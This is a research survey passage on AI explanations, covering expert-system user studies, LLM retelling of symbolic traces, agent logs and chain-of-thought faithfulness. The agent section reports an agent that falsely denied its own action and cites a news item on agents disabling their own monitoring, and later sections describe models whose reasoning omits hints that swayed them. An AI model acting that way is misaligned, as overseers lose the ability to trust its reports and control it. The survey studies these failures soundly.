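Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate. But their questionnaire asked about each requirement separately, so physicians never had to judge a program that was accurate but dogmatic. They are also inconsistent about how far the results apply. In a footnote, they write that they can't generalize with certainty to physicians nationally, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently.

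They advised designers to make explanations "understandable and persuasive". The MYCIN team's *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* similarly gives five reasons for wanting explanations (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion) and describes the last two as closely linked. But persuasion helps a doctor only when the program is right.

### Persuading auditors

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson directly tested whether explanations persuade users. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which gave three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules, a rationale (which the paper calls a "justification") and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and the rationale changed their attitudes most.

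This result supports Clancey's view that a list of rules leaves out something people want, but it is weak evidence about real expert systems. The sample of twenty people was small, and the system was a mock-up, so the experiment tested the content of the explanations and not whether a working program could produce them faithfully.

The outcome measured was also a change in belief. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, someone who accepts bad advice may not find out for a long time.

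Later writers have often counted acceptance as a benefit in itself. In a 2008 review, *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, Darlington recommends explanations partly because they make users more likely to follow a system's advice. Darlington also reports that experts tend to prefer rule traces, which they use to check a conclusion or resolve a disagreement with the system, while beginners use explanations to learn. *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995) found a similar split, in which experts requested a larger share of "how" explanations than novices did, and smaller shares of "why" and strategic ones. So the rationale that persuaded Ye and Johnson's auditors may not be what an expert would ask for when checking a doubtful conclusion.

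### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Users who accept the advice are right whenever the program is, and users who reject it are right whenever the program is wrong. Here are three invented sets of results:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
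| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Revealing explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 70% to 90% for right and wrong advice alike. Users then catch 2 of the program's errors instead of 6, and they make more correct decisions overall only because the program is usually right. If it were right about only 20 cases, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 38 to 26. Users make the best decisions with the revealing explanation, although they accept less advice than with the persuasive one.

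An experimenter who measured only acceptance would therefore prefer the wrong explanation. To show that people have become better at spotting mistakes, the experimenter has to include wrong advice and count how often people reject it, rather than measure only correct decisions.

Predicting what a program will do is also a separate skill from judging whether it is right. A grower who reads the rule "if it is Tuesday, there is a frost risk" can predict when the greenhouse heater will come on, but needs to know something about frost to see that the rule is wrong. Another grower, standing in a hot greenhouse, can tell that the heater shouldn't be on without knowing any of its rules.

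### Understanding and predicting the program

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of the behavior of a rule-like system built for the experiment, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested how well they understood the system. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the results as showing that rules helped people understand the system, especially rules that explained why it did something rather than why it didn't do something else. The test covered the system's behavior, so a high score doesn't show that someone would have noticed a bad rule.

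Van der Waa and colleagues ran experiments on advice about insulin doses, in which healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. Some got rules as explanations, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others got similar past cases in which the advice had proved correct, and a control group got no explanation.

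People who saw the rules were slightly better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but neither kind of explanation helped participants predict what the program would do in a new situation. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected the rules to help with both, because a rule includes the exact threshold.

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson studied a working robot with an explicit plan. The robot searches an area for people, and its plan gives different priorities to six top-level goals, such as avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save its battery. As the robot runs, it reports which parts of the plan are active, and a program highlights them on a diagram, in effect displaying a live trace.

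In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them also saw the display. In the second, 55 visitors to a science center in Bristol watched the robot in person, with the display on or off. Everyone then answered questions such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. A researcher scored the answers without knowing which group each person belonged to.

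| | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|
| Video: accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Video: said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% |
| In person: accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| In person: said they understood its objective | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, and both differences were statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence that showing people a trace of a real symbolic system helps them understand it. The video experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own judgment of how well they understand a system. The two groups were about equally likely to say that they understood the robot's objective, but the group that saw the display gave much more accurate answers.

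The scale of 0 to 6 fits the video experiment, which counted three questions worth two points each. Wortham and colleagues counted a fourth question in the second experiment, which should make the maximum 8, but they still give the scale as 0 to 6. The display also included readable labels for the robot's goals, such as "Detect Human", which more or less answer the question of what the robot was doing. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the plan run from the effect of reading the labels. Many people who saw the display still badly misunderstood the robot. Participants with science or engineering degrees suggested that it was making a 3D map, looking for certain colors or aiming for a black spot in a picture.

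A display isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its choices aloud. This improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds*, adds that the speech made people much more confident in reporting that they understood the robot, and suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

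### When the advice is wrong

Van der Waa and colleagues also measured how often people followed the insulin advice, including when it was incorrect. They had expected rules not to be very persuasive, because a rule is a dry statement of fact that gives no evidence that the advice is good. But both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this was because the explanations covered only a single decision and left out the underlying rationale.

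A rationale might well have helped, but their experiment didn't include one. Ye and Johnson's result is a reason for caution, since the rationale was the most persuasive of their three explanations. An experiment that gave people rationales for both right and wrong advice could show whether a rationale helps people judge advice or only makes them more willing to take it.

More recent experiments on wrong advice mostly concern other kinds of AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.515). This is similar to the persuasive explanation in the invented example. A combined score for following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice rose by 2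 to 4 percentage points, although people got no better at rejecting wrong advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people assessed claims with help from an AI system. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how much they relied on the system overall, or to how often they relied on it when it was wrong. They followed its advice more often when it expressed more certainty. One participant commented that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. The explanations may have helped that person, but the group results show no such benefit.

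People may follow a wrong suggestion even after a warning. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) told participants at the start of a driving task that some directions would be wrong, and that a wrong direction would always be the exact opposite of the right one, so anyone who recognized a wrong direction could still take the best route. But people struggled to reject directions that seemed to lead straight to the goal. If the goal was just to the left but a construction site was in the way, they might turn left even when they knew that the suggestion to do so was wrong. Some also ignored a correct detour because they hoped that the direct route would work. An explanation could therefore help people recognize an error without changing what they do.

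These three experiments don't settle whether traces help people catch mistakes in symbolic systems. A language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer, whereas an accurate trace can contain the mistake itself, such as a mistyped income in a loan application. But users have to read the trace closely enough to notice the wrong figure, and these results are a reason not to assume they will.

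### Preferences and performance

Researchers often ask people which explanation they like best, because that is much easier than measuring what they do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared the two methods. In one experiment, people made decisions with advice from an AI. Some saw *deductive* explanations, which apply a general rule to the case, and others saw *inductive* ones, which give examples. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with advice alone. Overall, 63% preferred the AI with deductive explanations, but overall performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

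This matters for the latest work on symbolic systems, much of which measures ratings. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations for belief-desire-intention agents, computed from an agent's goal tree and its trace. In his example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen (which requires a staff card), from a colleague named Ann's office, or from a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

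- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two parts of the explanation remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Getting either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen can't explain the choice between the cards. A test on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees confirmed that such contrastive questions make the answers significantly shorter.

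Winikoff then asked people to judge the explanations. He found some evidence that they preferred the shorter answers, and that these led to more trust, a stronger feeling of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. To his surprise, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations people thought less of the system after a full, accurate explanation than after no explanation. The results are ratings, so they don't show which group could have predicted the agent or found a fault in its plans.

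Other studies of explanations from planners and similar programs have the same limit:

- *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) tested a program that recommends schedules for a smart home. People who could ask it contrastive questions were significantly more satisfied with its schedule. They also rated their understanding of AI in smart homes slightly higher (5.80 compared with 5.57), but this difference wasn't significant.
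- *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) used an invented meeting schedule to compare explanations of different lengths. It asked people which one was easier to understand and which one they would be more likely to give to somebody else.
- *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, whether they preferred causal or counterfactual explanations of events in a smart environment. Before each scene, the researchers reminded them that all the explanations were factually correct, so the study couldn't test whether anyone would notice a false one.

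*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) comes closer to measuring error detection. Participants played two games with help from a planning program that sometimes recommended poor moves, and the researchers counted how often people followed good recommendations and avoided bad ones. Some participants saw only the recommended action. Others also saw either the subgoal it served or a chain of causal links from the action to the later steps it made possible.

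When the planner was reliable, people who saw subgoals performed best. When it was unreliable, people who saw causal chains did worse in both games than those who saw the other kinds of explanation. In a later assessment, people who had seen subgoals also did better than those who had seen only recommended actions, even if the planner had given them poor advice during training.

The causal chains resemble MAX's step-by-step reasons for moving blocks, and the subgoals resemble SHRDLU's. A player who knows the subgoal can compare a bad move with it. The experiment had only 15 people in each condition, so it needs repeating before designers rely on it.

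## Language models: retelling symbolic traces and explaining their own actions

SHRDLU and MYCIN turned their records into English using phrases that people had written in advance. A *large language model*, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write the English without such phrases. It can also take questions in the user's own words, which is why *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) puts language models between a planning program and its users.

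In that arrangement a symbolic program makes the decisions and the language model only retells them. In many newer systems the language model chooses the actions itself and then explains them. A model that retells a symbolic trace can get the reasons wrong, but someone can check its account against the trace, whereas there is usually no such record of the reasons when a model explains its own choices.

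### From a solver's facts to a paragraph

Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo (2026), in *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization*, split the retelling into two steps. Their example is a Sudoku puzzle in which a user asks why a cell can't hold a 2. A tool for explaining answer set programs exports the derivation as a list of facts. Templates turn each fact into a stiff sentence, and a language model joins the sentences together. In adapted form:

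```
facts from the solver
    node: (2,2) holds 2    false    row constraint
    node: (2,4) holds 2    true     given
    link: (2,2) holds 2    depends on    (2,4) holds 2

after the templates
    "(2,2) holds 2" is false because of a row constraint.
    "(2,4) holds 2" is true because the puzzle gives it.
    The first statement depends on the second.

after the language model
    Cell (2,2) can't hold a 2, because the puzzle already
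    puts a 2 in cell (2,4) of the same row.
```

The alternative is to skip the templates and give the model the raw facts with a short guide to what they mean. Seven specialists in answer set programming compared the two methods on 15 sets of Sudoku explanations, without knowing which was which:

| | Raw facts and a guide | Templates first |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the solver's facts | 73% | 79% |
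| Logically correct | 82% | 92% |
| Logically incorrect | 7% | 2% |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| Preferred | 28% | 46% |

Templates helped, but the first row is still worrying because the specialists judged about a fifth of the results unfaithful to the facts, even though the model had accurate sentences to work from. Some of this may be disagreement between the judges, who agreed less about faithfulness than about correctness. In a separate test on requests to a fashion shop, models that received the facts without a guide often left out important values.

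### Reasons left out and reasons made up

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, counted the omissions. One of their programs plans a six-semester university degree. When a student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4, the system adds that placement as a constraint and has a solver find a minimal set of constraints that rule out an equally good plan. Like xclingo's trees, this is a proof built after planning, not a log of the planner's search.

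The eight reasons in the set together explain why students can take Programming Fundamentals no later than semester 3. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so semester 5 is the last chance to take it. Students must first take Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, which run only in spring, so they need one of those by semester 4. Programming Fundamentals must come before both.

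When the prompt gave the eight reasons as a plain list, GPT-4o's explanation included only three. It replaced the rules about spring and autumn with a remark that university rules may restrict timing, so the student couldn't have worked out from it that semester 3 was possible. When the prompt also showed how the reasons were connected, the explanation included all eight.

Across 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans, the connections raised the average share of reasons included from 64% to 84%. For a second program, which schedules projects, the share rose from 69% to 85%. The plain list was good enough when there were fewer than five reasons. The score counts only omissions, so an explanation that included every reason and added a false one would still get 100%.

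Another of their examples shows how a false reason can arise. GPT-4o was given the plan and the course data, but not the solver's analysis, and was asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in *semester 3*. It replied that placing the course there would violate the timing of prerequisites. Nothing prevents that placement, and a plan with the course in semester 3 is just as good. The question implied that there was an obstacle, and GPT-4o supplied a false one. By contrast, when SHRDLU was asked why it had dropped a block it never dropped, it looked for the event, found none, and rejected the question.

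*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested whether a complete log is enough to prevent this, using a simulated robot that runs memory exercises. The robot picks its next action by repeatedly working through a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan that here has 33 nodes. The researchers ran the robot twice, changing one fact about the simulated user between runs, such as how good the user's memory was. They then asked what caused the first difference in the robot's behavior. They knew the right answer in advance because they had made the change themselves.

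They compared two small language models with a program that searches for causes by changing earlier facts and recomputing the outcome. The models got the same log, descriptions of the robot and its task, and examples of correct explanations.

| Method | Found the changed fact | Runs that cited a nonexistent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 100% | 0 of 196 |
| phi4, asked for one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
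| phi4, asked for several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

The comparison somewhat favors the search, because it returned about ten explanations per question, and as many as 37, and succeeded if the right one was among them, whereas the model could give only one. Much larger models would probably invent fewer variables. But a log doesn't contain the results of counterfactual tests, so a model that only reads the log has to guess them.

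Sometimes the trace comes from a different program than the one being explained. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain agents whose workings they couldn't inspect. They trained a decision tree to copy an agent's behavior, then had a language model describe the path through the tree. In a search-and-rescue game, one agent explored every room before clearing any rubble, and the path consisted mostly of checks for unexplored rooms. When this agent had a long-term goal, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 18 of 20 cases from the path and in 8 of 20 from examples of the agent's behavior.

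This is a reconstructed explanation because the model is describing the copy, even if it describes the path faithfully. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants without technical training struggled to spot invented facts in the explanations, which is a good reason not to rely on readers to check them.

### Checking the prose against the trace

Numbers are the easiest thing to check. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires that every number in an explanation appear in the source, and that the stated contributions add up to the stated total. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the values from prose and ordinary code compares them with the originals. The model may extract a value wrongly, but the comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

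Using a second language model as the judge is less reliable than using fixed rules. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) used fixed rules to check 300 generated summaries about healthcare shares, and all 6,252 numbers matched the input. The rules flagged 79 summaries, all for the word "regulatory" in a phrase about missing data. That fault may be trivial, but GPT-5, which judged the summaries from the same input, flagged only 14 of the 79, so it treated the same phrase differently from one summary to the next.

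Checking that numbers match also can't establish that a sentence is true. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an account and its limit, where a sentence can include both correct figures and still misstate which is larger. It proposes scoring the share of an explanation's claims that the evidence supports. That score still misses omissions, because an explanation consisting of one true claim gets full marks. To find omissions, a checker has to look for each step of the trace in the prose, as Lera-Leri and colleagues did.

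The greenhouse controller's log, in which R2 fired at 2 degrees (under its limit of 3) and then R1 fired on the frost risk, shows how the three checks differ. Here are four possible retellings:

| Retelling | Numbers match | Claims supported | All steps included |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was 2 degrees, under the limit of 3, so there was a frost risk and the heater came on. | yes | yes | yes |
| There was a frost risk, so the heater came on. | yes | yes | no |
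| The temperature rose from 2 to 3 degrees, so the heater came on. | yes | no | no |
| The night was clear and dry, so the heater came on. | yes | no | no |

The last mistake is the hardest to catch, because the facts fit R3 even though it never fired. Only someone who checks the claim against the rules that fired will notice it.

Few systems thoroughly check a language model's explanation against the symbolic trace. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes medical reports based on a rule engine's proofs. Its audit tests whether each proof step has premises, a rule, a conclusion and a reason, but doesn't trace every sentence of the report back to a step.

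Some developers avoid the problem by not using a language model to write the explanations. Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, worked with financial rules from the Bank of Italy. Their method analyzes the rules in advance, finds the patterns of reasoning they can produce, and prepares text for each pattern. Colombo and Ceri guarantee that the resulting explanations are correct and complete, and warn that a language model may omit critical information. Their method also avoids sending confidential data to an outside company.

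*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) uses a language model only to read the question. Suppose someone asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. The model extracts the number of people, seven, and the number to keep apart, three. A mathematics program finds 6 ways to seat the other four and 24 ways to place the three in the gaps between them, then multiplies to get 144. The program records each step, and a separate routine that doesn't use a language model turns the steps into prose, so the prose can't contain a step the program didn't take.

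The model can still misread the question. If it extracted two people to keep apart instead of three, the program would faithfully explain how to reach 480, the answer to a different problem. On a standard set of 5,000 mathematics problems, Moxia got 4,780 right and declined to answer the rest. Bruno could see those problems while building it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

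### When the language model chooses the actions

An *AI agent* is a language model running inside ordinary software that lets it use tools. The model generates a request, such as to read a file. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next request. Since every action passes through the software, a few lines of code can log them all. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) lists what these logs usually contain, including the actions, the tools' outputs and timestamps.

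Suppose an agent replaces the greenhouse controller. Its instructions are to protect the plants, and its log for the same night might be:

```
21:14:02   read_thermometer()   →  2 degrees
21:14:05   read_sky()           →  clear, dry
21:14:09   set_heater("on")     →  done
```

This log records actions as well as anything the rule-based controller produced, but it doesn't contain R1, R2 or R3 because the agent has no such rules. If the grower asks why the heater came on, the model may reply that 2 degrees is under the safe limit of 3. The cause could have been the temperature, the clear sky, or both together. Neither the log nor the reply, which is just more text from the same model, establishes which it was.

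By contrast, *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes a rule engine that sorts genetic variants. For each variant, the engine records which rules it evaluated, whether each condition held, the values involved, and which rule fired.

Davis put accuracy first in TEIRESIAS, which was possible because MYCIN recorded its history tree as it tested the rules. Nothing similar connects a language-model agent's explanation to its choice, so people have to test whether the explanation is accurate. The explanation may also be wrong about what the agent did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied its own action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

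Checking a false denial against the log is enough to expose it, and software can make this check routine. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* describes a method in which a language model lists the commitments an agent appears to have made, with a pointer to the log for each claim. Fixed checks then remove any claim without support. This keeps the account of events faithful to the log but doesn't show why the agent made its choices.

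That requires rerunning the agent with something changed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a medical system, Decision2Care, whose design makes this easier. Instead of writing free text, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, such as whether to order a test, and ordinary rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system stores the question, the probabilities and the patient's state at each step, so a doctor can remove one test result and run the decision again. Whenever the system had stuck to a wrong diagnosis, this kind of audit traced its rising confidence to a single imaging report. The doctor can learn which evidence mattered this way, but not why the model gave it so much weight.

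Reruns are harder to interpret for language models because, unlike the greenhouse controller, they can respond differently to identical input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that many tests of explanations therefore suit language models poorly, and notes that removing a comma can change the output. If the agent leaves the heater off in a rerun where the thermometer reads 5, the grower would need to repeat both the original run and the changed one many times before concluding that the temperature was the reason.

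### Do models mention what influenced them?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Reasoning models* are specially trained to do this at length. A chain of thought looks a lot like a trace, but it is text that the network generates, and it omits much of the computation behind each word.

The standard test is to introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. It counted only cases where adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, so the hint must have had an effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

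In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for a related model without the reasoning training. So the rate depends a lot on the model and on the hints. It can also depend on whether a hint is harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Testing only harmful hints would have made its explanations seem almost completely reliable.

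The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

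In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the counterfactual test to the content of a question. They used a second language model to rewrite one detail at a time, measured how much each detail affected the answer, and compared this with the details that the explanation presented as important. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

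Researchers can sometimes look inside the network. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives the right total, so checking the arithmetic would not have shown that the explanation was wrong. The model presumably learned the description from text written by people and learned to add in some other way.

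### The case for reading them anyway

Chains of thought can still be informative despite this evidence. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made the main argument for this in a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. A simple hint can change an answer without any written reasoning, so a model doesn't need to mention it. When they made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed that work. If that holds generally, chains of thought are least reliable about small influences on an answer and most reliable about long, difficult plans, which are often what people want to know about.

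Some evidence also suggests that the written steps usually support the answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested a model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers to logic problems. The model attempted each of 500 new problems four times, and the researchers used a theorem prover to check the reasoning whenever the final answer was correct. In 89.4% of the attempts with correct answers, the earlier statements logically implied the answer. For a model trained directly on correct proofs, the figure was 97.7%.

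This shows that the steps were mostly valid, which makes them useful to anyone checking the answer, but not that the model used them to reach it. The schoolbook account of 36 plus 59 would have passed the same audit, even though the model added the numbers differently.

### Can a model report its internal states?

A model could in principle do better if it had some access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. This dependence must be internal, so a report doesn't qualify if the model only identifies a recurring subject by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, and not just produce a word that the state makes more likely.

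To test this, researchers apply the same counterfactual test inside the network. They find a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept, add it while the model is running, and ask the model whether it detects a change. Because they know what they added, they can check the model's report.

Some results are positive. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept while a model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. The text was the same with and without the added concept, so the model couldn't have found the answer by rereading. With some prompts, it did better than chance at reporting whether a concept had been added and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the visible text fixed, varied where it made the change, and found that the model's reports followed the change.

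But doing better than chance is far from dependable. These tests also concern states that researchers had planted, so they don't show that a model can report why it chose one action over another.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) gives a mostly negative result on whether a model reports an internal pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Before that training, they asked about it in many ways, including while the pattern was active, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The lack of reports was therefore not evidence that the pattern was absent.
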